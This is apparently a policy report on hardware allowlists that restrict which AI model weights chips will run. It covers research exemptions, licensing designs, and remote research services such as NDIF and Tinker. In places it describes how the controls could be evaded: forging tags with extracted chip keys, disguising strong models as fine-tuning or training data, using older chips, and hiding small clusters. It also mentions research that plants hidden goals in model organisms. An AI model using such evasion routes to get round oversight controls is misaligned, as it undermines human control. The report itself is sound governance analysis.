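An exemption that still guards against misuse has to depend on what the base model can do. The certificate scheme described in the first section includes such an exemption to address the objection that it would stifle research and harmless tinkering. GPUs would require a certificate only for dangerously powerful models, such as those that reach ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards. Anyone could alter and run a weaker model. The argument for exempting weaker models is that a more powerful model can do more damage once somebody removes its safeguards.

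The table compares the three exemptions, each applied alone, on the assumption that only the 70-billion-weight model is above the capability limit. The times are based on Scher and colleagues' optimistic speed.

| Work | Training FLOP | Runs below 10²² FLOP exempt | Clusters of up to 16 H100s exempt | Weak models exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a 1.4-billion-weight model on 300 billion tokens | 2.5 × 10²¹ | Allowed | Allowed; takes 2 days | Allowed |
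| Train a 12-billion-weight model on 300 billion tokens | 2.2 × 10²² | Needs approval | Allowed; takes 16 days | Allowed |
| Fine-tune a 6.9-billion-weight model on 305 million tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | Allowed | Allowed | Needs approval |
| Silence one attention head in the 70-billion-weight model and save it | None | Allowed | Allowed | Needs approval |

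Since most interpretability papers have studied fairly weak models, the capability exemption would cover much of the field's past work. It could also cover sparse autoencoders, which cannot answer questions or write text by themselves.

It is hard to decide which models are weak. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability, but they say nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. This matters less for fine-tuning, because the base model already exists and the authority can test it. But Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it into one that causes catastrophic harm, so a proper test would include attempts to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes.

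The chip would also need to recognise an altered version of an exempt model, which it can't do from a hash. The number of weights is easy to check but a poor guide to ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on the MMLU test. Gpt-oss-20b has about 20 billion weights, while GPT-3 has 175 billion.

A more reliable design would limit both capability and computation. The chip would start from a model on a list of weak ones, count the FLOP spent on further training, and sign the new weights if the total stayed below a limit. This would stop someone from building a strong model on top of a weak one. But the chip would have to monitor training and detect a strong model disguised as training data, which is much harder than comparing two hashes.

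Even if all this worked, the exemption would not cover studies that alter the strongest models. Researchers could not freely test whether unlearning lasts in a model that could help someone make a weapon, or plant a hidden goal in a model capable of pursuing it skilfully. They would have to get permission as named people or institutions, or study weaker models and hope the results carried over.

### Do findings from small models hold for large ones?

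Some interpretability tools built inside one model also work in another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. One of their tools was a refusal direction, a steering vector, computed from harmful and harmless instructions, that makes a model refuse even harmless requests. They then ran the same prompts through a second model and fitted a formula that translates the first model's activations into the second's.

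They measured how much of the effect remained after translation. For example, if a model's own refusal direction raises refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 50%, and a translated one raises them from 0% to 27%, the recovery is 27 / 50 = 54%. The average recovery was also 54% when they fitted the formula on ordinary questions. When they added just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, the average rose to 102%, so the translated directions worked as well as the models' own. Random directions recovered 1% or less.

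The tests covered 11 models with 1 to 72 billion weights, and differences in size hardly mattered. In a 70-billion-weight model, a steering direction taken from a 1-billion-weight Llama model had 101% of the effect of the larger model's own direction. A researcher might therefore develop a steering tool on an exempt small model and try it on an approved large one, unless a check on weights and code prevented this.

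The result also concerns abilities that small models already have. Besides refusal, Armstrong and colleagues tested tools for recognising correct answers and the sentiment of a review. If a behaviour appears only in strong models, a small one contains nothing to translate. They also cite a less encouraging study by Syed, in which a translated direction for misaligned behaviour had about as much effect as a random one.

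*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) also supports using small models. It examines how far the active features in a sparse autoencoder stay the same when a sentence is translated, written in another script or reworded. The main pattern held in Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters and in a Llama model with 8 billion.

Other findings change with model size, and not always in the same direction. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) describes a method for languages whose words a model usually splits into many tokens. The method finds where the pieces come back together inside the model, then uses this information to add longer tokens to the vocabulary. In tests on four Qwen models with 0.8 to 9 billion weights, the savings generally grew with size, although the 4-billion-weight model was an exception. Researchers with only the smallest model would therefore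 have underestimated the method.

Researchers limited to small models would have made the opposite mistake with *LatentLens* (2026), overestimating how well its method works on large ones. The paper introduces a way to put into words what a model's activations represent at each part of an image. In the Molmo family, the descriptions were interpretable 86% of the time for a 7-billion-weight model and 78% for a 72-billion-weight one. Two other large models scored 33% to 35%, while two smaller ones scored 55% to 62%. These models differ in more than size, so the comparison does not prove that size was the cause.

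Small tests are a particular problem for architecture research because the benefit of a new design can grow with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A researcher who stopped at the smaller scale would have greatly underestimated the transformer's value.

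Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that researchers must test such methods at many scales. An exemption up to 10²² FLOP would leave plenty of room for this, and a trend across several model sizes is much better evidence than a result from one small model. But a trend can change outside the tested range. All these comparisons relied on access to larger models, without which nobody could have known which small-model results were misleading.

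### Would the exemptions last?

A limit on computation becomes more permissive over time, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep supervising the same capabilities, the authority would have to divide its threshold by three every year. The limit of 10²² FLOP would fall to 3.3 × 10²¹ after one year and 1.1 × 10²¹ after two, and the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia run would lose its exemption after about 15 months. If the cluster limit fell at the same rate, a single H100 would exceed it after about two and a half years.

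The threefold figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and mainly covers the first stage of training. Most newer estimates are higher, but they vary widely:

- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of similar ability directly and finds yearly reductions of between 2 and 400 times, with a median of about 10. It describes this method as quite unreliable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives the same research's estimate as about 6.
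- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds reductions of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. The institute behind the treaty has thus published figures far above the one the treaty uses.
- Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, guesses 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.
- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates only 1.6 when the training data and the size of the model stay the same.

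The choice of estimate makes a large difference to how long an exemption would last.

| Yearly reduction | Threshold after one year | Threshold after two years | 1.4-billion-weight run loses its exemption after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (Gundlach) | 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.9 years |
| 3 times (Scher and colleagues) | 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 15 months |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP | 7 months |
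| 60 times (MIRI, upper figure) | 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 4 months |

At the highest rate, even fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens would need approval within two years.

The lowest estimate is a poor basis for a threshold because it excludes gains from better data, which people trying to match an existing model can also use. MIRI's figure is closer to what an authority needs, since it measures how little computation others need to reach an existing capability, but it depends on few models and on subjective weights. Some of the measured progress may also apply mainly to large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as computation increases, so a threshold near 10²² FLOP might not need to fall as quickly as one for the largest models. However, its experiments used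 no more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and its results for larger runs are extrapolated.

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still found that estimates of such efficiency gains differed by a factor of ten or more. A threefold gain per year is probably too low an estimate for this purpose, but nobody knows the right figure well enough to publish a schedule that researchers could plan around.

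A study that was exempt when it began might need approval before it finished, because the limits could be lowered. If waiting would endanger security, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the computation and cluster limits immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need approval from the executive council. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), another proposal for international control, would also let an agency lower its computation limit to compensate for better algorithms.

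Scher and colleagues hope that the treaty's restrictions on efficiency research will slow the fall. If the restrictions worked, the thresholds could stay where they are for longer. But some academics would want to use the exemption for efficiency research, and the more of it they did, the sooner the exemption would shrink.

Lower cluster limits would also be harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find facilities with more than about 10,000 H100s but might miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues think finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A limit of two or three chips would therefore mainly restrict universities and others who declare their equipment, because anyone willing to hide a few servers would have a good chance of evading it.

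A capability limit would not have to fall as algorithms improved, so any model exempt at the start could stay exempt, and researchers could finish the work they had begun on it. But new models would exceed the limit at ever smaller sizes. If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell tenfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²² in three years, about a week's work for 16 H100s. Researchers could still alter the old models, but fewer and fewer people would be using them.

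## Could licensed researchers be exempted?

Researchers whose work falls outside such exemptions would need a research licence, which would let them run models not on the allowlist. The licence could cover a person, an institution, a project, everything derived from one base model, or a set of machines.

### How would a chip recognise a licence?

The designs below are hypothetical. They use components described in the first section, mainly digital signatures, hashes and the secret keys that manufacturers store in chips.

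The simplest exemption is a licence for a set of machines. The authority signs an expiring list of exempt chips, and any chip on an unexpired list skips the allowlist check. Researchers could change anything on those machines, but so could anyone else with an account.

A licence for a person needs a secret key, perhaps stored on a card like a bank card. The chip sends the card a random number and the card returns a signature. In a toy version, the public numbers are 3 and 33 and the secret number is 7. If the chip sends 4, the card calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 16, as the signature. The chip then calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the number it sent. Real keys are so long that nobody can work out the secret number from the public ones.

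A personal key works well for a researcher at her desk. But on a shared university cluster, her job may start at three in the morning after two days in a queue. She would have to leave her key with the cluster's software, so the chip would verify only that the job came from her account, not that she had submitted it herself.

With an institutional licence, the authority signs the university's key and the university signs the keys of its staff and students. The chip checks both signatures. A new student could start on the day the university issued her key.

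A chip with a project licence could recognise new weights by attaching a signed tag, containing the file's hash and the project's number, to each file it saves. When somebody loads the file again, the chip would check the tag instead of the allowlist. The tag would show that the weights came from the project, but not that the researchers followed their plan. Anyone who extracted the secret key from one licensed chip could also forge tags for other models.

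A base-model licence could use similar tags to cover everything derived from, say, Llama 3.3. But someone could replace all of Llama's weights with another model's and call the result fine-tuning. Preventing this would again require the chip to monitor the training.

| Licence covers | What the chip checks | What the holder can change without asking again | Who can run the new weights after publication |
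|---|---|---|---|
| A set of machines | Whether it is on the signed list | Anything, on those machines | Users of licensed machines |
| A person | A signature from the person's key | Anything the licence allows | Other licensed people |
| An institution | The institution's signature and the user's | Anything the institution allows | Members of licensed institutions |
| A project | The project's licence and the tag on each file | Anything within the plan | Only the project's members, unless the authority lets others load its files |
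| A base model | The licence and a tag naming the base model | That model's weights, but not its architecture | Others with a licence for the same base model |

Under any of these licences, the holder could post her weights online, because the chip restricts running a file but not copying it. Readers without a licence could download the file, but controlled chips wouldn't run it until the authority added it to the public allowlist. Older chips would run it immediately, so the authority might forbid her to publish some weights. At conferences that hide authors' names from reviewers, the project number in a tag may also reveal who did the work.

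### One student's project

Suppose a PhD student in the United States has a new method for making a model unlearn dangerous biology. She applies for a project licence to create 240 sets of weights from two base models, as in the earlier hypothetical study.

In her application she lists the base models, the training data, the GPUs, the people involved and an end date. She also explains how she will store the weights. Her university would probably make her supervisor the licence holder, because he will still be there after she graduates.

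The relearning test is the most difficult part of the review, because a successful attempt to restore the removed knowledge produces the kind of model the allowlist is meant to stop. If the reviewers forbid the test, the researcher can't show that her method works. They might let her run it on licensed machines if she deletes the weights after measuring them, but then nobody could examine those models later.

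In the fourth round, her method works on one base model and fails on the other. Her plan allows her to adjust the step size or rewrite the error formula. But to find out why the method failed, she wants to try a third base model with a different architecture, which requires an amendment to the plan. She has to work on something else until the authority decides.

Her co-author in Brazil wants to look inside the unlearned models for traces of the lost knowledge. She can send him the files, but his chips accept only the Brazilian authority's signature, so her American licence has no effect on them. The quickest solution is to add him to her licence and let him use her university's machines remotely. He would then compete with her colleagues for GPUs.

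Suppose a sceptical reader without a licence wants to check the result after publication. If the authority has put the final models on the allowlist, she can prompt them and, under a weight check, probe their activations. But she can't retrain the models or repeat the relearning test, on which the paper's main claim depends, unless she gets her own licence, even though the check might take an afternoon.

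### Registration for research on Schedule I drugs

American drug law has a similar system, in which scientists must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to study Schedule I drugs. Schedule I is the strictest category and contains drugs, such as heroin and psilocybin, that the government considers open to abuse and without accepted medical use.

*Drug Control*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the process. A scientist first gets approval from her state and her institution. The DEA then checks that her application is complete, inspects the laboratory and looks into her background. Meanwhile, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses her qualifications and the scientific merit of her plan. She has to renew the registration every year.

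Published waiting times differ. Strait (2020), testifying to Congress for the DEA, said the two agencies took 52 days on average. R Street's *How a Drug's Schedule I Status Restricts Research* (2023), a think tank's explainer, gives an average of 95 days from receipt of a complete application. The figures may not measure the same thing, so they don't show that the process became slower. DEA officials told GAO that the longest delay usually comes before the application is complete, while they wait for missing documents.

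The whole path to an experiment takes much longer. *Practical considerations in the establishment of psychedelic research programs* (Barnett, Vest and colleagues, 2024) reports that one to two years or more can pass between developing a study plan and giving a volunteer the first dose. Part of that time is spent on things like treatment rooms and clinical-grade drugs, which an unlearning study doesn't need.

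According to Barnett and colleagues, a scientist who wants to add a second Schedule I drug has to submit the same documents as for a new registration and should expect a similar wait, although some report a faster one. The DEA instructs researchers in its manual to wait for specific approval before making smaller changes to a study, but it usually doesn't reply. Barnett and colleagues also found that inspectors interpret the security rules quite differently from one another.

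The system has still accommodated a growing field. According to GAO, active registrations for psilocybin research rose from 32 in fiscal year 2018 to 181 in the first half of fiscal year 2023, when the total for all Schedule I drugs was 842. An AI authority could face far more applicants, since most academics surveyed by Khandelwal and colleagues fine-tuned models or trained small ones.

In the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), the U.S. Congress tried to make registration easier:

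- A scientist who already has a research registration for Schedule I or II can start work on a new substance 30 days after notifying the government. If she has no registration, the government must register her or begin formal proceedings to refuse within 45 days. Both deadlines apply only if one of three federal departments conducts or funds the research, or if the FDA has permitted the drug's use in human trials.
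- A registered researcher can let colleagues at her institution work under her registration unless the government objects within 30 days. She is answerable for what they do with the drug.
- One registration can cover several sites that belong to the same institution in the same city or county. A university had complained to GAO that it needed a separate licence for each building.
- A registered researcher can make small amounts of a drug, including derivatives of it, if she has told the government about this beforehand.
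- If the government adds a substance to Schedule I while a scientist is studying it, and she already has a Schedule I registration, she can continue as long as she applies within 90 days. She has to stop only if she withdraws the application or the government moves to refuse it.

The rule on derivatives is close to what the student needs for her 240 models. The last rule would help researchers whose model drops off the allowlist or whose exemption ends halfway through a study.

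It is too early to tell whether the changes work. The government had to issue detailed rules by 16 January 2026, and three senators complained in *Heinrich, Cassidy, King Press DOJ on Status of Bipartisan HALT Fentanyl Act* that it had missed the deadline. It had still issued none by 16 July, according to *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026) by SSDP, a student group that campaigns for more liberal drug laws. SSDP says members who tried the new route received no help. Its *U.S. Attorney General Misses Legal Deadline to Issue HALT Fentanyl Research Guidelines* reports that one of them had also filed a standard application.

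The Act took effect on the day it became law, so a scientist could at least argue that she may start after 30 days without an official response. A chip would not run her model until it received a valid signature, regardless of the law. Drug law also doesn't restrict most new chemistry. The Act bans a family of possible molecules, defined by five kinds of change to fentanyl, but a chemist who makes something unrelated to any controlled drug doesn't have to register. An allowlist, by contrast, forbids every new model until someone approves it.

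### Access to platform data in the European Union

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act shows how slowly a new permission system can start. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to give data to "vetted" researchers who study the risks these services create. Under European Commission guidance (2025), applicants must belong to a research institution, protect the data, request only what they need and publish their results free of charge.

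The regulator in the country where a platform is based makes the decision. Much of the work therefore falls to Ireland, whose media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is responsible for 15 of the 25 services, according to the regulator's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

The application portal opened on 28 October 2025. One team applied that day through the Dutch regulator for access to data from TikTok, which is based in Ireland. The team reports in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) that the Irish regulator rejected the request 114 days later, on 19 February 2026, because it failed five of the seven requirements. Among other things, the team had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers, shown clearly enough that they were independent of commercial interests, or adequately explained what they would publish, given the need to protect personal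 data.

A Commission official told Brandstätter (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026) that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026 and none had yet received any data, but that the process was improving. On 19 May, the Commission and national regulators had met the platforms to help get the first requests started (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

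These results come from the first seven months of a complicated new procedure, and later applicants may do better. Platforms also have to prepare and hand over the data, whereas a student with an open-weight model already has what she wants to study. But a rejected DSA applicant can still study whatever the platform makes public, while a student without a licence could not run her altered models on a controlled chip.

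### The refused exemption for AI research

An exemption can also cover everyone who meets certain conditions, without individual applications. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, but every three years the Librarian of Congress adopts exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. People who want an exemption must provide the evidence for it, and the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) recommends one only if the evidence shows that the legal conditions are more likely than not met.

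In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended more than two dozen exemptions but refused one for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. An official told IPWatchdog that the refusal was not a judgement on the research (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the head of the Office thought the problems researchers described came from other companies' control of online platforms, not from section 1201. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* also reports that an exemption would therefore not have solved them. Another federal agency had supported an AI exemption similar to the existing one for security research.

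A law that exempted researchers from the allowlist would be useless unless it also made someone issue the signatures that the chips require. Exemptions under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act at least allow researchers to break the lock themselves, but a tamper-proof accelerator would be designed to stop them from doing so.

Exemptions that need regular renewal are also insecure. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) points out that researchers who use software to analyse large collections of text have no permanent right to break digital locks, because their exemption comes up for review every three years. Many trade associations want to limit or cancel it. The next round of decisions is due in 2027. A PhD often takes longer than three years, so a student who relied on such an exemption could lose it before finishing.

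### Who would benefit, and who would be left out?

Licences would allow work that no allowlist entry could cover. The student could create all 240 models under one licence, and other researchers could build model organisms that a safety test ought to reject. The authority would know who was responsible for each project. It could also issue licences that expire every week and stop renewing one after misuse. Ending renewal would stop further work on controlled chips, but it couldn't recover weights that someone had already copied.

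The effect of revoking a licence depends on what it covers. If one person misused an institutional licence, revoking it would halt every project at the university that relied on it. Licensing each project separately would limit the disruption to one project but require more applications.

Small institutions would have the most trouble getting licences. In drug research, registration cost $296 a year in 2023, according to R Street, but a laboratory also needs a safe that weighs at least 750 pounds or is fixed to the building. *Bridging the Regulatory Chasm in Investigator‐Initiated Human Subject Cannabis Research* notes that even experienced institutions may have to install safes, surveillance and tracking systems. An AI authority might similarly require secure server rooms and staff to keep records. A small college might have to meet these costs for a single project, whereas a rich university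 could spread them over dozens.

A British case shows how licensing can end a research project. Researchers were developing relatives of the drug MDMA to treat movement problems in Parkinson's disease. When shops began to sell similar substances for recreational use, the government banned a broad group of compounds that included theirs. *Illegal Drugs Laws* reports that the researchers had to stop because some of the sites involved couldn't afford licences. This is the researchers' own account, and they want the law changed.

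Independent researchers could not apply if the authority copied the DSA's requirement of an institutional affiliation. Students could usually work under a supervisor's licence, but a supervisor answerable for everything a student does has a reason to refuse an unusual project. A fast route like the American one would also favour groups that already have government grants. Newcomers accounted for most of the gain in the mouse study, so a system that mainly serves established groups could lose much of the benefit of open access.

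### Could better rules reduce the burden?

Broader permissions and firm deadlines would shorten the student's wait. Suppose she waits 95 days for her first licence and another 95 for an amendment to add the third base model, or 190 days in total. Under the American deadlines of 45 days for newcomers and 30 for people already registered, she would wait 75 days. If her first licence also covered any open-weight model of similar ability, she would not need the amendment, and the total would fall to 45 days.

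Deadlines work best when an agency's silence counts as approval. The FDA does this for human drug trials, which can begin if it raises no objection within 30 days. But Barnett and colleagues warn that the FDA's comments sometimes arrive so late that a team has only 24 to 48 hours to respond before the agency suspends the study.

A chip needs a signed licence, so it could not treat the authority's silence as approval. Instead, the authority's computer could automatically issue a licence on the day of the application, valid from day 30 unless an official cancels it. The chip would need a clock that its owner can't change and a way to receive cancellations. An overworked authority might also approve a dangerous project by default, or reject every difficult application on day 29. It could reduce this risk by limiting automatic approval to existing licence holders, as the 2025 Act does for drug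 researchers.

Mutual recognition would let the Brazilian co-author run the student's files on his own chips. Each country's chips would have to accept the other authority's signature, and one careless authority could then license people in both countries. The authorities could limit this risk by recognising only projects that both had reviewed, but the student would then need approval from both. Fast procedures at home don't by themselves make it easier to work across borders. The 2025 Act, for example, leaves the rules for importing and exporting drugs unchanged.

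None of this helps the sceptical reader, who has no project of her own. The authority could offer a replication licence, which would let her or anyone else run a published study's code on its base models for 30 days, including with different random seeds. It could grant these licences automatically, with little risk, for studies of invented facts, such as those about fictitious authors in OpenUnlearning. A licence for the student's study would let strangers restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, so the authority would probably want to know who they were first.

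## Could the work be done on unlocked or sealed research hardware?

An authority could set machines aside for research instead of deciding what each researcher may run on ordinary chips. It could lend out unlocked chips, fund a shared service that runs experiments remotely, or open sealed facilities where researchers can run almost anything but can't freely take data or weights away.

### Lending unlocked chips

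An unlocked chip would be an ordinary accelerator without the allowlist check. Current GPUs have no such check, so research on it would look much like research today. The difficulty is the conditions of the loan, and Apple's experience with iPhones gives some idea of what these might be.

A normal iPhone runs only software that Apple has approved, which makes it hard for outside experts to look for security flaws. Since 2020, Apple has lent selected experts special iPhones through its Security Research Device programme. Borrowers can open a command line and run their own tools with whatever permissions they choose. Under the terms Apple published at the launch, a loan lasts 12 months and can be renewed, the phone must stay on the borrower's premises, and only people authorised by Apple may use it.

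Borrowers must promptly tell Apple about any flaw they find, and they can't discuss it with others until a date Apple sets, usually the day it releases a fix. Ben Hawkes, who then led Google's Project Zero security team, complained that this rule excluded his group, which normally publishes flaws after 90 days whether or not a fix exists. Apple said in 2023 that participants had found 130 serious vulnerabilities, so the programme has been productive even without researchers who reject its terms.

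A similar rule could do more harm in AI research. Apple can fix a phone with an update, after which the researcher is free to publish. But a developer can't recall an open-weight model, so its flaws may never be fixed and the researcher may never be free to publish. The authority could avoid this by lending the chips itself and leaving publication decisions to the researchers.

A stolen chip would also be more dangerous than a stolen research phone, because it would run any model for whoever had it. The expiring list of exempt chips from the previous section would help. If the authority renewed the list every week, it could leave out a missing chip, which would then go back to enforcing the allowlist.

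Personal computers offer a less drastic way to unlock hardware. Most of them use a standard called UEFI Secure Boot to check the software that starts the operating system. The firmware contains a list of trusted keys, usually including Microsoft's, and starts only software signed with one of them. On most PCs, an owner can add her own key, then sign and run an operating system she has modified. The check stays on, so it still blocks software that an intruder has altered.

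On some machines, removing Microsoft's Secure Boot keys also blocks the graphics card's start-up software. In 2012, Microsoft prohibited manufacturers of Windows devices with ARM processors from letting owners turn Secure Boot off. Free-software groups criticised the rule.

The authority could let universities add a signing key to their own chips, which would then run weights signed by either the authority or the university. Other owners could not add keys, because an allowlist that every owner could extend would restrict nobody. The university's computer could sign each new file automatically, so the student with 240 models would not have to wait between rounds. Remote attestation could report which keys a chip accepts, so the authority would notice if someone added another.

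Neither kind of unlocking gives researchers more computing power. Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs, and few groups could borrow that many for themselves.

### Sending experiments to a shared service

A shared service keeps large models running and lets many researchers experiment on them. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) already does this for open-weight models. Northeastern University developed it, and it runs on computers at the University of Illinois. Researchers use it through NNsight, the software described earlier that stores an experiment separately from the model.

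Suppose a researcher wants to silence one attention head in Llama 3.1 405B. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the request goes through these steps:

1. On her laptop, she downloads an outline of the model from Hugging Face, a website that distributes models. The outline contains the layers and their sizes but no weights. Hugging Face gives it only to people whom the model's developer has authorised.
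2. She writes a few lines of Python that specify the prompt, the head to silence and the results she wants. NNsight doesn't run them yet. It turns them into an "intervention graph", a list of operations and the places where they connect to the model's own steps. It can also check for some errors, such as lists of numbers with the wrong length.
3. NNsight saves the graph as text and sends it to NDIF.
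4. NDIF passes the graph to the main machine for that model, which sends it on to the others. Each machine gets the whole graph but holds only a slice of the weights.
5. The machines run the model and carry out her operations between its steps.
6. The main machine collects the values she asked to save and puts them in storage.
7. NDIF notifies her laptop, which downloads the values and inserts them into her program as if it had calculated them itself.

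NDIF already has the model in memory when a request arrives, which saves a lot of time. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran NNsight on their own machine, loading the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 took about 6 seconds, while patching activations for 32 prompts took a third of a second. In their tests, NDIF was faster than a dedicated machine for models with about 3 billion weights or more, because the time to send a request hardly depended on model size.

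Several people can use the same copy of a model because their changes are temporary, and anyone who changes weights changes only a copy of them. By contrast, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that each user of Garçon, Anthropic's internal research system, needs a separate copy of the model because Garçon lets researchers run any code, which could interfere with other people's experiments.

The operator could also inspect intervention graphs and automatically refuse any that update weights or try to download them. Harmful steering would be much harder to recognise, because it uses the same additions and multiplications as harmless steering.

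The graph could partly solve the problem of sharing edited models. In the earlier example, a researcher silenced an attention head and saved the model, but her colleague couldn't load the new file. With NNsight, she could send him the graph instead. He would run it on the original model through NDIF and get the same outputs, although there would be no edited model file.

### What NDIF offers now

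NDIF's *Get Started* says the service hosts several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models, and gives researchers free access once they register. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also names gpt-oss-20b, the older model GPT-J, and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. Users can ask NDIF to load other models, including training checkpoints. This could help people who study how models learn, but only if somebody has already trained the model and saved its checkpoints.

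The service has some important limits:

- It doesn't offer closed models such as Claude or GPT-4. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could technically support the same kind of access without giving up their weights, but the companies would have to agree.
- According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users need an affiliation or a collaborator in the United States. The Brazilian co-author from the previous section would qualify through the American student, but a Brazilian group working alone would not.
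- Its design suits short experiments, some of which take a fraction of a second. NNsight can express training loops, so a researcher could probably train a small probe this way. Training thousands of sparse autoencoders would take up machines that other people need.
- NNsight works with custom architectures, but NDIF provides pretrained models. Someone with a new architecture would still have to train it elsewhere.

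NDIF's funding is temporary. The NSF, a US government agency that funds science, announced a $9 million grant, which is only a little more than three times the estimated cost of training the larger Olmo 3 model. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal grant record, shows that the government had committed $6.2 million by August 2025 and that the grant runs until 30 April 2028. If the grant ended today, researchers could move their experiments to their own GPUs and install the NDIF software for free. Under a weight-and-code check they would need a licence to do that, so the end of a single grant might stop many projects at once.

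A central service could also change its models in ways that researchers don't want. Bau (2024), who leads NDIF, writes in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* that one safety benefit of such a service is that it can update models automatically when someone discovers a new risk. But if the old version disappears, nobody can repeat earlier experiments on it. The operator would need to keep old versions for research even after replacing them for other users.

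### Fine-tuning on somebody else's machines

NDIF is mainly for studying existing models, while Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, is for training them further. The company's *Tinker* reports that the service opened to everyone in December 2025 and announces support for Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduces the company's own open-weight model, which has 975 billion weights and that customers can also fine-tune on Tinker.

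According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the user provides the data and the training loop, the program that decides what happens at each step, and Tinker does the heavy calculation. The user's program relies on three main commands, forward_backward, optim_step and sample. The first measures the model's error on some examples and calculates how changing each trainable weight would affect that error. The second updates those weights, and the third generates text from the model. The user repeats the first two until she is satisfied.

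She can also write her own formula for the error, an option that appears in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*. This makes Tinker more useful for research than a service that only fine-tunes models in a standard way. For example, a student could try the unlearning method described earlier by telling the program to minimise

L = −L_forget + λL_retain

L_forget and L_retain are again the errors on the forget set and the retain set. She could create all 240 models of the hypothetical study on Tinker, then retrain them to see whether the lost knowledge returns. If a company let researchers make model organisms from a trillion-weight model, a university would need much less equipment.

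However, Tinker trains only LoRA updates, the compressed kind of weight change, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Thinking Machines Lab, which sells the service and so has an interest in the claim, believes that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many important purposes. Even if that is right, an attacker might still succeed by updating all the weights of a model that resists relearning with LoRA. Researchers who could use only Tinker could not test for this.

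Tinker's three main commands also don't return the model's activations, so the student would need another service to look for traces of forgotten knowledge. In principle, she could use NDIF and include her LoRA update in the intervention graph, because the update only adds the product of some small matrices to a layer's output. Both services would have to offer the same base model.

At present she can download her trained weights from Tinker and run them elsewhere. An authority with an allowlist would probably object, since anyone with an older chip could run a harmful model made this way. The authority could license the company's machines on condition that trained weights stay on them. Other researchers could then check her work only through that company, and only while it kept her models and stayed in business.

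### Working inside a sealed facility

A sealed facility would give researchers more freedom than either service. They could write any program, change any weights and train new architectures, as long as everything dangerous stayed inside. Similarly, some national statistics offices already let researchers analyse confidential records in a secure environment, and staff check the results before releasing them.

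The facility could rely on guards, locked rooms and computers without an internet connection. It could also use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that shields a program and its data from everyone else, including the people who run the machine. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, explains how a TEE could protect a company's model weights and its customers' conversations.

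A TEE keeps its memory secret even from the operating system, which normally controls everything on a computer. It can also produce a signed report of the program it is running. It disables debugging functions such as breakpoints that pause a program, traces that record its steps, and counters for events inside the chip.

An accelerator with this protection receives encrypted weights and holds the decrypted version only in its private memory. It encrypts the output before sending it back. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the accelerator also turns off debugging and measurement functions while it works, because someone could use them to bypass the protection.

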